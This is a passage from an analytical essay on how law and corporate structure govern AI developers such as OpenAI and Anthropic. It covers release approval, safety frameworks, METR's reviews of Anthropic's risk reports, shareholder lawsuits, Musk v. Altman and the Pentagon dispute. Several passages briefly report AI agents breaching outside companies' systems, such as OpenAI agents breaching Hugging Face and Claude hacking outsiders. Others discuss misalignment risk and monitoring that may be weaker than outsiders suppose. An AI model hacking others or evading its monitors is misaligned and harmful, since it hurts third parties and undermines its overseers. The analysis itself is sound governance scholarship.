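| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Test models, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents, secure the models | None in the Act, but a voluntary code gives a board committee or independent body the job of oversight | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

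None of these laws requires directors to personally approve a model. SB 53 comes closest to addressing the problem at Blue Bell, where warnings reached managers but not the board. It requires large developers to let employees report dangers anonymously, and to share those reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. A report accusing a director of wrongdoing need not go to that director. With this channel in place, directors will struggle to claim that no warning could have reached them.

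SB 53 also requires a company to follow its own published framework. If managers skip a test that the framework requires, the company may be breaking California law, and a board that knowingly lets them do so is much more exposed to liability than the directors of SolarWinds were. A $1 million fine is small for a large AI company, but a European fine of 3% of yearly revenue would be $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in revenue, which could give shareholders a much bigger loss to sue over.

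The weak point is that each company writes the framework it must follow. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of Anthropic's safety policy by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, eleven other companies adopted similar ones, and lawmakers in California, New York and Europe then built on them. The first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time.

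Anthropic has since loosened that commitment. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces criticisms by Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode. Calvin complains that the third version of the policy drops Anthropic's promise to slow down or stop unilaterally. He also says Anthropic wrote a second, weaker document, its "frontier compliance framework", with no binding rules on its internal use of models. Dario Amodei replied that Anthropic needed both changes for flexibility. He also listed things the company had done for safety to its own disadvantage, such as supporting SB 53 when regulation was unpopular.

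Flexibility has some value because a rule written in 2023 may not suit a model built in 2026. But it also leaves shareholders and regulators with less to enforce. If the document that counts under SB 53 contains few commitments about internal use, directors can let managers do almost anything with an unreleased model without breaching it.

### Who approves a release at OpenAI

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which it revised in April 2025, contains its rules on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Employees test whether a model has reached a "High" or "Critical" level of ability in any of these areas. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them during development as well.

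After an internal advisory group makes its recommendation, Altman or someone he designates decides whether to release the system, although Altman has perhaps the most to gain from a successful launch. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release, but its approval isn't required, so the launch may go ahead if the committee is too busy to object in time. If approval were required, the launch would have to wait for the committee.

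OpenAI sometimes delays models over safety concerns. Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) mentions one such delay around the beginning of October. These delays suggest that OpenAI is cautious, but a delay that Altman chooses doesn't show whether Zico Kolter's committee could impose one on him. The two delays that the committee requested are better evidence of that.

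### Who approves a release at Anthropic

In 2024 Anthropic said its board was ultimately responsible for approving high-stakes decisions, such as releasing new frontier models. Two of the four directors were then Anthropic executives, and a third represented an investor. Under the safety policy that applied in 2025, the chief executive and the "responsible scaling officer", who oversees the policy, decided whether a model's safeguards were adequate. They had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead.

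As Stokel-Walker noted, the prospectus does not make clear who now makes the final decision. The directors could still overrule Amodei on a release, but they would have to take the initiative.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, relies heavily on Risk Reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A change in April let the trust request an outside review of these reports. Anthropic also let the trust approve the choice of reviewers and gave it a right to regular briefings. The trustees cannot use these powers to stop a launch, but they gain a source of information that management does not fully control, which could help them decide whether their directors are asking hard enough questions.

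The most important decision may also come before a public launch, when a company lets its own staff use a model. Employees use new models for months before customers do, and a model that can hack or sabotage its developer's research is dangerous from the first day. A board that considers only launches would miss this earlier decision. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on how the company reviews a model before its staff begin to use it.

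Shareholders' first complaint against Blue Bell and Boeing was that their boards had no committee to oversee safety. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee with two members, Liddell and Narasimhan. Liddell is a former official in Donald Trump's White House, according to KSL. Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, according to Anthropic.

That is useful experience, because drug companies also have to decide whether the evidence of safety is good enough when a delay would cost a lot of money. But regulators study the company's data themselves and make the final decision on a new drug. No regulator has to approve an AI model before Anthropic releases it, so a mistake by the committee could go uncorrected. Narasimhan also has a full-time job running Novartis. Two part-time directors can read a summary and question the people who wrote it, but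 they can't repeat the tests.

### Are the risk reports good enough?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several parts of Anthropic's Risk Reports. Its reviews are the best public evidence on the quality of the material available to Anthropic's directors.

In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and badly framed, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if the report had been its only evidence, but later information, including its own tests of the model, persuaded it.

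The next report, in August, ran to 186 pages. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined for METR its claim that misalignment, meaning AI systems acting on goals their developers did not intend, posed a low risk of catastrophe. Their best guess in October was that the risk from Anthropic's models as of July was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate" to rule out misalignment confidently, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

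Why a model's risk is low matters more to a director than the conclusion that it is low. Good safeguards may also work on the next model, but if the current model is safe only because it isn't capable enough, that reassurance no longer holds once Anthropic builds a better one, which it is trying to do. A director who read only the conclusion would have had an accurate view of the risk in July but been poorly prepared for the following year.

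Anthropic could have vetoed this review or removed parts of it, but it did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Five days earlier, Anthropic had announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It said that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate, and that it wanted them to understand its systems nearly as well as it does.

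Better access brought a different problem. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, the evaluators again agreed that the risk had been low in July, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared the wording of the public and private versions of the August report. The public version said that AI had made Anthropic's research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version estimated the factor at just below two and added that it was plausible the true figure was higher. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97.

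Anthropic also removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the company's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the removal made METR's work harder to check and said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

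Anthropic's directors should still be able to see the redacted material, because Delaware law lets directors inspect company records for any purpose reasonably related to their role. But they have to know what to ask for, and a director who read only the public version of the August report would have been more certain than the people who wrote it.

Sometimes managers don't know either. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the report, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the automated filters that catch dangerous requests. The company had not noticed the gap earlier, so even if its directors had asked the right questions about chemical and biological weapons during those months, managers could have unknowingly given them wrong answers.

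### The man who wrote OpenAI's safety reports

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in early October after three and a half years and published an essay in *The Atlantic* arguing that AI companies are not careful enough. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he wants the industry to work as rigorously as a nuclear plant and blames OpenAI's culture rather than a missing rule. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

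Robinson's main argument is about OpenAI's habit of releasing a model, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. In a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are growing as the systems become more capable. In one of his examples, OpenAI's own agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

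He is one former employee, and colleagues who stayed may disagree, but he knew better than almost anyone how the company turned test results into the documents that accompany a launch. If he is right that the schedule left too little time to work carefully, directors who rely on those documents should ask what the staff didn't have time to check.

The people who could answer that question have also kept changing. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving as the company merged its safety work with research, and that it had disbanded another safety team in February 2026 after 16 months. Working closer to researchers may help safety staff influence a model early, but bad news may then have to pass through managers whose main job is to finish the model.

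The duty of oversight can do little about a hurried culture. OpenAI has an advisory group, a written framework and a committee that meets, so a shareholder could hardly claim that its directors made no effort to set up an oversight system. The Hugging Face breach matters more in law because it gave the directors a specific warning. Breaking into another company's computers is normally a crime, but courts have not settled whether a developer commits a crime when its AI agent does so without instructions. If the agents broke in again and the directors had changed nothing, the directors would look much like Boeing's board after the first crash.

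Anthropic has had similar incidents. According to Mowshowitz, it told Congress in a letter that the cases in which Claude hacked outsiders were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, and later backed away from the letter. Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. Directors who first heard that explanation would have had reason to think the problem was already fixed.

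Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and from experts chosen with reasonable care. That protection weakens once the directors have reason to distrust a report. Anthropic's directors can now read METR's criticisms of the company's methods, and OpenAI's can read Robinson's essay. Neither document shows that anyone broke the law, so a director could read both, ask a few questions, record the answers in the minutes and be fairly safe from a lawsuit.

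## Who can take a board to court for neglecting the public?

Almost nobody can sue directors for giving the public's interests too little weight. Large shareholders of a public benefit corporation can try, and an attorney general can intervene when a charity's assets or purpose are at stake. Everyone else can sue only over some other wrong, such as an injury or a false statement that cost them money.

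### How many shares it takes

Section 367 of the Delaware Code lets shareholders sue to enforce the balancing duty only if they together own at least 2% of the company's shares on the day they file. If the shares trade on a national exchange, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less. The section's older wording, *Derivative suits* (2019), covered only suits that shareholders bring on the company's behalf. The section now covers every kind of action, so shareholders can't avoid the threshold by suing in their own names.

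Anthropic's listing therefore made its directors much easier to sue. At the company's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, shareholders needed $19.3 billion of stock to meet the 2% threshold. Now they need $2 million, or about 24,100 shares at the offer price of $83, so 241 people with 100 shares each could sue together. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) put the company's value at that price at $1.5 trillion, so the 2% rule alone would have required $30 billion of stock. OpenAI has not listed, and at a valuation of $1.25 trillion its threshold is $25 billion.

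| Possible claimant | Stake | Enough to sue over the balancing duty? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of OpenAI Group in October 2025 | Yes |
| Microsoft | About 27% of OpenAI Group in October 2025 | Yes |
| An OpenAI employee with $10 million in shares | 0.0008% | Only with about 2,500 equally rich colleagues |
| Amazon or Google | More than 13% of Anthropic each, in shares without a general vote | Yes, because section 367 counts shares and not votes |
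| Long-Term Benefit Trust | One Class T share in Anthropic | No |

The Foundation and the trust have less need to sue than other shareholders, because both can replace directors.

To sue on the company's behalf, shareholders with a big enough stake must normally also have owned shares when the board made the decision. They must first ask the board to sue, or explain why asking would be pointless. Any damages go to the company, not to the people it harmed, and the charter may excuse the directors from paying them. A court order that blocks a decision or makes the directors reconsider it would be more useful.

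A small shareholder who won such a suit would lose little on their shares. In the hypothetical release example, waiting costs the owners of a $1 trillion company $1 billion, so someone with $2 million of the shares would lose $2,000. The legal fees would be far higher, but a charity or pension fund might still think the suit worthwhile. Shareholders who think the board has been too generous to the public can also sue under Section 367.

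### The first ruling on the balancing duty

The shareholders who brought the first such case were worried about their own money. MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation that lends to international students in the United States, urgently needed cash in January 2025 to meet a condition of its loans. Two investment firms, Tilden Park and King Street, held nearly $109 million of its debt and about a quarter of its shares. They offered $20 million more if they could turn that debt into shares at a small fraction of the 2021 price, which would raise their stake to nearly 85%.

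A committee of three directors with no stake in the deal hired its own advisers and looked for better offers before approving it. Holders of more than half the shares had asked for a vote but didn't get one. Investors with nearly 30% sued the three directors for breaching their duties and the two firms for helping them do so.

Delaware's Court of Chancery dismissed *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (Cook, 2026) on 29 July. Vice Chancellor Cook held that the directors of a public benefit corporation have no duty to get shareholders the best price when control changes hands. He didn't have to decide if judges might still examine whether such directors acted reasonably, because the investors had alleged nothing that would remove the law's usual protection for directors' decisions about how to balance competing interests.

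The investors had complained that the committee should have searched harder for a better deal. Cook pointed out that this concerned only the shareholders' money, one of the three interests the directors had to consider. The investors later argued that the committee had never balanced the three interests, but they had left this out of their complaint and had no evidence for it. They had not used their right as shareholders to ask for the company's records before suing.

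A shareholder who wanted to sue on the public's behalf would first get the board's minutes, then allege that the directors approved an AI model without finding out how it might hurt outsiders. If the minutes showed a short discussion of the danger, she would probably lose.

Cook also made extreme decisions harder to challenge. He treated the question of whether any sensible person would approve a decision as a test for waste. For a decision to count as waste, the company would "literally have to get nothing whatsoever for what it gave". A board that exposed outsiders to an expected loss of $4 billion to earn its shareholders $1 million might pass that test, because the company would have got something. But nobody had told Cook of any harm to outsiders, and another judge might read the same words differently in a case about a dangerous product.

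Lawyers who advise companies welcomed the decision. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (2026), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, concluded that boards should have "significant protection and flexibility" if they are informed and disinterested and have a rational purpose. The law firm Weil noted that Delaware courts had still issued few rulings on these directors' duties, although nearly two dozen of the state's public benefit corporations had listed on a stock exchange or planned to. No Delaware court is known to have ruled that a board gave the public too little weight.

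### Users and injured strangers

People harmed by an AI system cannot sue over the balancing duty, for a practical reason. OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity, and if all of them could sue, about eight billion people, including OpenAI's competitors, could challenge every release and every delay. But excluding the public leaves enforcement to shareholders, who may well have gained from the board's neglect.

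An injured person can still sue the company under ordinary injury law. Fortune reported in June 2026 that OpenAI faced several wrongful death suits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to self-harm and violence. A claimant in such a suit doesn't need to own shares or show how the directors weighed shareholders' interests against the public's. To win compensation, she has to prove, for example, that the company was careless or its product was defective, and that this caused the harm.

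Causation may be hard to prove if the victim had other troubles, and the claims come only after the harm. American courts generally require an actual or imminent injury, so someone who faces only a slightly higher risk of catastrophe has no standing, the legal right to bring a claim. In the release example, the added chance of an accident is 0.1%, so in 999 cases out of 1,000 the risk injures nobody and no court considers whether the board should have taken it.

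### Investors who relied on a safety promise

A company that lies about safety may have to pay its investors even if the lie hurt nobody else. Under American securities law, people who bought shares can sue over a false or misleading statement that mattered to investors. They usually have to show that the speaker knew it was false or was reckless about the truth, and that the statement caused their loss. If the error was in a prospectus, they generally don't need to prove that anyone meant to deceive them.

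Suppose a listed AI company states that it tests every model for its ability to help build biological weapons, but its managers know that they skipped the test on the latest one. Someone buys 1,000 shares at $83, and the price drops to $73 when a newspaper reveals the skipped test. The buyer has lost $10,000 and may have a good claim for it. Thousands of others may too, and their claims together could be much larger than a regulator's fine.

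Investors who sue over a misleading statement can find it hard to prove that the statement caused their losses. Investors in Twitter won a jury verdict against Elon Musk over what he said before he bought the company. In July 2026 the judge upheld most of it but rejected the part about one tweet, because the investors had not given enough evidence that the tweet caused their losses, according to Mealey's *Judge Mostly Upholds Verdict Against Musk In Stock-Price Manipulation Case* (2026). The same requirement would matter a great deal in a case about AI safety. If a company understated the risk to the public and its share price didn't move when the truth came out, investors would have no loss to claim for.

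Securities law also punishes companies only for what they say, so a board that openly announced it would skip the tests would have deceived nobody. Courts tend to dismiss claims over vague assurances, such as a statement that a company takes safety seriously. This gives company lawyers a reason to prefer such assurances to promises that outsiders could check.

### Attorneys general and charities

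Under charity law, people who run a charity must use its property for its stated purpose. As Latsonas explains, donors and the people a charity is meant to benefit usually cannot sue to enforce that purpose, and the job falls mostly to state attorneys general, who represent the public. An attorney general can ask a judge to stop a charity from selling its assets for less than they are worth, to recover money that insiders took, or to remove directors who ignore the charity's purpose.

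These powers gave California and Delaware their leverage over OpenAI's restructuring in 2025. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, said at the time that "we are not shy to go into the courtroom". She and her California counterpart can sue without owning shares or waiting for an accident. But nobody can make them sue, and they have many other duties. They are also more likely to enforce the conditions they agreed with OpenAI than to challenge the structure itself.

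No charity controls Anthropic, so attorneys general have much less power over it. Latsonas thinks Delaware's attorney general could in principle sue a public benefit corporation that abandoned its purpose. But the Delaware Code's rules on these companies give attorneys general no role, so they would have to use more general laws, such as those against deceiving consumers.

### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years, tried to enforce its charitable purpose himself. On 5 August 2024, he sued Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI in a federal court in California. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) describes his two main claims. The first, breach of charitable trust, was that they had used money given for a charitable purpose for something else. The second, unjust enrichment,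 was that they had gained from this at the charity's expense. He also accused Microsoft of helping them by investing $10 billion in 2023.

Musk asked for hundreds of billions of dollars, Altman's removal from OpenAI's board and an end to the company's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. His financial expert witness attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to his donations, about 3,500 times the amount he gave.

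Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told the jury that "you can't steal a charity". He accepted that OpenAI's nonprofit owned about a quarter of the business, but compared the arrangement to a museum's gift shop taking over the museum and selling the Picassos. OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk's donations had no conditions and that OpenAI had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind (The Decoder, 2026). Altman and Brockman testified that Musk had demanded control, stopped giving money when his co-founders refused, and sued only after starting a competitor, xAI.

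A group of former OpenAI employees supported part of Musk's argument without suing. In a brief filed by the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, they urged the court to take seriously the limits OpenAI had accepted when it became a nonprofit.

The case depended on when the alleged wrong had happened. Musk had three years to bring the charitable trust claim, so the breach had to have happened, or first become discoverable to him, after early August 2021. OpenAI argued that he was too late because his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and the for-profit arm dated from 2019. Musk answered that the breach was not complete, or that he didn't know of it, until Microsoft's investment in 2023, which he said had removed the caps on investors' profits. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers twice refused to end the case early on this ground because the two sides disagreed about the facts.

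After a three-week trial, nine jurors decided unanimously on 18 May 2026 that both claims had been filed too late. They deliberated for less than two hours and decided only the questions about timing. The claim against Microsoft failed for the same reason. The jury was only advisory, so the judge had the final decision, and she adopted the jury's finding the same day. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it, according to Michigan Public (2026).

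Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose. The jurors answered only questions about timing, so William Savitt, who led OpenAI's defence, was wrong to say they had found that Musk's stories were "not facts". Musk was just as wrong to say that only the date of the theft was in doubt, because no court has found that a theft took place.

The time limit makes a mission hard to enforce, because an organisation can drift away from it over many years. A donor who sued in 2019 would have been told that the nonprofit was still in control and that investors' profits were capped, but one who waits until the change is obvious may find that it began too long ago to sue over. Such a case is also expensive, and the person who could afford it was a competitor whose motives OpenAI could easily attack.

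Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge suggested he might struggle. Appeals courts rarely overturn a trial judge's findings of fact, and the date when Musk should have known about the alleged breach is largely a question of fact. The use of an advisory jury, which is unusual, could complicate the appeal. Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, said in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that an advisory verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court, which would have to review the judge's own decision. No appeals court is known to have ruled by early December 2026. If Musk won an appeal on the time limit, a court would still have to decide whether anyone had breached a charitable trust.

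## Do these structures change what companies do?

The judge in Elon Musk's lawsuit never decided whether OpenAI had kept to its mission, so the best evidence about these structures is how companies behave. In other industries, directors who were allowed to help outsiders rarely did. Foundation ownership may have more effect, though the evidence is mixed. AI companies have made safety decisions that cost them money, but the founders' views or the company's reputation usually explain those decisions at least as well as the board, trust or nonprofit does.

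### What directors asked for when selling a company

Some US states have constituency statutes, which give directors the legal freedom to protect people other than shareholders. In *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain*, Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita (2020) studied what directors did with that freedom. They read the terms on which private equity firms bought 105 listed companies, incorporated in 18 of these states, between 2000 and 2019. Private equity managers have strong incentives to raise profits, so directors who cared about employees had good reason to ask for protection against layoffs.

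In 95% of the sales, the directors negotiated no limits on the buyer's freedom to dismiss employees. In the few sales with limits, employees could not enforce them. Some buyers promised to keep the headquarters in place or continue local donations, but only in vague terms. The published version, *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (2022), calls such protections "generally cosmetic". Shareholders meanwhile received far more than the earlier market price, and executives often secured extra payments or a job with the new owner.

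Bebchuk and colleagues think the directors didn't protect workers because they had no incentive to, since doing so could lower the sale price and the directors' own gains. They also tested two other explanations and found them unconvincing: that the directors were unsure what the statutes allowed, and that they worried shareholders would vote against a sale that protected workers.

The sample of 105 sales excludes those that never happened, so it can't show whether a statute might help employees by encouraging a board to refuse a sale altogether. Nearly all these statutes also only permit directors to consider people other than shareholders, whereas the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) must do so. One company in the sample, the chemicals maker MacDermid, was subject to a Connecticut law that did require it. According to *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain*, the terms of its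 sale were much like the others. A single sale proves little, but this one is relevant because Connecticut's law, like the balancing duty, required directors to consider several groups without specifying how much weight each should get.

### What investors see in a public benefit corporation

Most research on PBCs covers their charters and funding, not their conduct. Chen and Mezzanotti (2026), in *Breaking with Shareholder Primacy*, identified every PBC registered in Delaware by the end of 2024, more than 6,000. Among startups founded between 2013 and 2021, 11.2% of PBCs raised venture capital within three years, compared with 5.6% of other companies. The gap narrowed to about 2.9 percentage points after they adjusted for year, industry and state and excluded companies that converted later.

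Investors with social aims explain much of this. A venture firm became 13 percentage points more likely to invest in a PBC in a given year after it raised a fund with a stated social purpose. When states told public pension funds to consider only financial returns, the share of local venture deals that went to PBCs fell by 0.9 percentage points, from an average of about 1.2%. Companies also rarely forced the form on their investors. Of the companies that converted to a PBC and raised venture capital, nearly 80% converted in the same quarter as their first venture investment or later.

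These investments ended in a stock market listing at least as often as comparable ones. If PBC directors regularly gave up large profits to help outsiders, investors who cared about returns would probably avoid PBCs. Perhaps social purpose attracts enough customers and staff to pay for itself, or perhaps the directors seldom give up much. The data cannot show which is true, because Chen and Mezzanotti measured companies' funding and sales, not their effects on other people. An earlier study, *The Future or Fancy?* by Dorff, Hicks and Davidoff Solomon, suggests that PBC status may be a secondary factor in venture investors' decisions.

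Reputation is a common motive for adopting such a form. *Benefit Corporations* (Rocca, 2025) reports on a survey of 118 Italian companies that had adopted a similar one. The main reason their managers gave was to strengthen trust among the people they dealt with. Companies that want trust may also deserve it, but a survey of managers can't show whether these companies did.

Dammann (2024), in *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*, compared the charters of all 19 PBCs that had ever been listed (excluding shell companies formed to buy another business) with those of similar ordinary companies. Some PBC charters had several clauses that reinforced the social mission, while others had none. Companies whose law firms had more experience with PBCs were more likely to include such clauses, so inexperienced lawyers, rather than insincere founders, may explain some of the weak charters. Dammann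 studied legal promises, and a company with a strong charter may still behave badly.

Freeing directors from shareholders can also backfire. In *What are the Costs of Weakening Shareholder Primacy?*, Bennett, Stulz and Wang (2025) found that after a 2017 Nevada law weakened shareholder primacy, the market value of companies incorporated there fell by more than 4% relative to their assets, and their environmental and social performance got worse. But the law also protected directors and officers from shareholders' lawsuits, according to the economists' summary for the Cato Institute. The damage may have come from that protection rather than from the freedom to consider other people's interests. The law also created no mission guardian with the power to replace directors, which the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust have.

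### Companies that foundations own

Foundations control many large companies in northern Europe, including the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Schröder and Thomsen, 2025) compared such companies with others of similar size in the same industry, using data on 296 listed companies from 2001 to 2020. The foundation-owned companies' yearly return on assets was 2.4 to 2.8 percentage points higher. They also appear to have cut fewer jobs during the 2008 financial crisis, though the statistical evidence for this is weak.

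In *Foundation Ownership and Sustainability*, the same two researchers compared the social and environmental ratings of 178 listed companies in 28 countries, on a scale from 0 to 100. Foundation-owned companies scored about 10 points higher than similar family-owned ones. They did not score significantly higher than companies owned by ordinary investors, which is the more relevant comparison for an AI developer. The ratings depend on what companies disclose, and foundation-owned companies may disclose less because they have less need to impress investors.

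Founders rarely give a failing company to a foundation, so part of the financial advantage may have existed before the foundation took over. Schröder and Thomsen think this is unlikely to explain all of it, because the foundations had owned their companies for 44 years on average. They also disclose that several foundations, including Novo Nordisk's, helped pay for their research. Draheim and Franke (2017) found less favorable results in Germany, where foundation-owned companies employed more people relative to their size but were slightly less profitable. Wages, hiring and firing were about the same as at other companies.

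Danish research by Thomsen and others found that foundation-owned companies borrow less, survive longer and replace their managers less often. A patient owner might let an AI company take six more months to test a model, but might also be slow to dismiss a chief executive who ignored the results.

Novo Nordisk's foundation acted quickly in 2025 after the company lost ground to Eli Lilly in the market for weight-loss drugs. The company's chair and six other directors left after a disagreement with the foundation over how much of the board to replace, and the foundation's own chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, became chair of the company's board. The foundation had real power, but it used that power to try to fix the business rather than to make the company sacrifice profit for the public.

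Two findings from this research bear on OpenAI. Schroeder and Thomsen cite earlier work that found companies were more profitable when the foundation's board was more independent of the company's. At OpenAI, most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. The second finding is that foundation-owned companies listed on a stock exchange earned lower returns and invested less than unlisted ones, perhaps because outside shareholders wanted quicker results. Neither finding is about safety, and environmental ratings of companies such as breweries are a poor guide to how a foundation would handle a dangerous AI model.

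### Models that companies held back

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at breaking into computer systems, and decided not to sell it to the general public. It let selected organisations use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own software, and promised them up to $100 million in free use. Two months later it began selling a model of the same class to the general public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

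Anthropic gave up two months of wider sales of its newest model, and the danger was real. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had jumped to about seven months ahead of the trend, though it was less sure of the practical gain in finding them. But the company also had commercial reasons for caution. An attack using the model could have brought lawsuits and new regulation, while the restricted release brought publicity and goodwill from large customers. Anthropic may also have lacked the computing power to serve everyone who wanted the model. Public accounts do not mention a vote by the board or any action by the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

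Anthropic was already holding models back before the trust existed. It says it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. ChatGPT came out that November and became hugely popular, so Anthropic may have given up an early lead by waiting. The company was already a PBC, but the trust did not get its special shares until 2023. The founders' views are a simpler explanation for the delay than the company's legal structure.

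OpenAI has made similar choices. In 2019 it withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for nine months because it feared that people would use it to produce disinformation. A week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model adapted for security work, only to users it had vetted. OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the company both times, but no public evidence shows that its directors insisted on the restrictions.

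The clearest case of a mission guardian acting involves the safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified that the committee had twice asked the company to delay a model. The committee met no resistance, so outsiders cannot tell whether managers would have waited anyway. They also cannot estimate what the delays cost.

Google, which has an ordinary corporate structure, also held back a chatbot, LaMDA, before ChatGPT appeared. Its managers worried that false and offensive answers could damage a company that people relied on for accurate information. After ChatGPT succeeded, Google hurried to catch up and announced a competing chatbot, Bard, in February 2023. Fear for its reputation had made Google careful even though it had no body charged with protecting a mission, but it became less careful once waiting threatened its business.

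### Refusing the Pentagon

Anthropic took a larger financial risk in February 2026. It had a contract with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million, but did not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded permission to use the model for any lawful purpose, and Dario Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, said he would label the company a risk to the military's supply chain, which also threatened its sales to defence contractors.

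Anthropic sued on 9 March, and its executives told the court that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked the measures because she thought the government was probably punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second supply-chain label, based on a different law, while it considered Anthropic's challenge.

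The refusal also brought benefits. Within days, Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store, and many AI researchers at other companies publicly supported Anthropic. Mowshowitz puts the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter. Anthropic kept growing despite the dispute, although nobody knows how much it would have earned otherwise. Amodei could hardly have counted on this when he refused, because the government was threatening to cut off a large part of his market.

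Amodei explained the refusal in his own name, and no public account shows that the board or the trust made the decision. Their existence may still have helped him, because a chief executive whose investors could replace the board would have had more reason to worry about losing his job. The PBC form also let him say openly that some uses were wrong, without having to argue that refusing them would be profitable.

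OpenAI, also a PBC with a mission guardian, reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's announcement. It agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes but said the contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and using the models to direct autonomous weapons. Critics doubted that the wording ruled out either use. Sam Altman admitted the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added clearer limits on surveillance a few days later. Altman answered the criticism himself, and there is no public evidence that the nonprofit asked for the changes. Anthropic's and OpenAI's legal forms are too similar to explain on their own why the companies responded so differently.

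An ordinary company has also turned down military work. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. That October it also dropped out of bidding for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying that the work might conflict with its new AI principles and that it lacked some required certifications.

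*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* predicts that employees who own shares will push an AI company towards profit, but at Google they opposed a military contract. Many of them could easily have found jobs elsewhere, and the contract mattered little to the value of their shares. But by 2025, when Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons, its staff had less influence and its competitors were seeking military customers.

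### Promises to pause

On 24 February 2026, two days before Amodei refused the Pentagon, Anthropic replaced its promise to pause development whenever it could not make its models safe enough. Under the new policy, it would delay a model only if it believed both that it was ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped while its competitors raced ahead.

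In this case, Anthropic's existing policy required the board to approve such changes after consulting the trust. The trustees therefore had a chance to object, in the same month that they gained the right to elect a majority of the board. The change went ahead, whether or not any of them objected.

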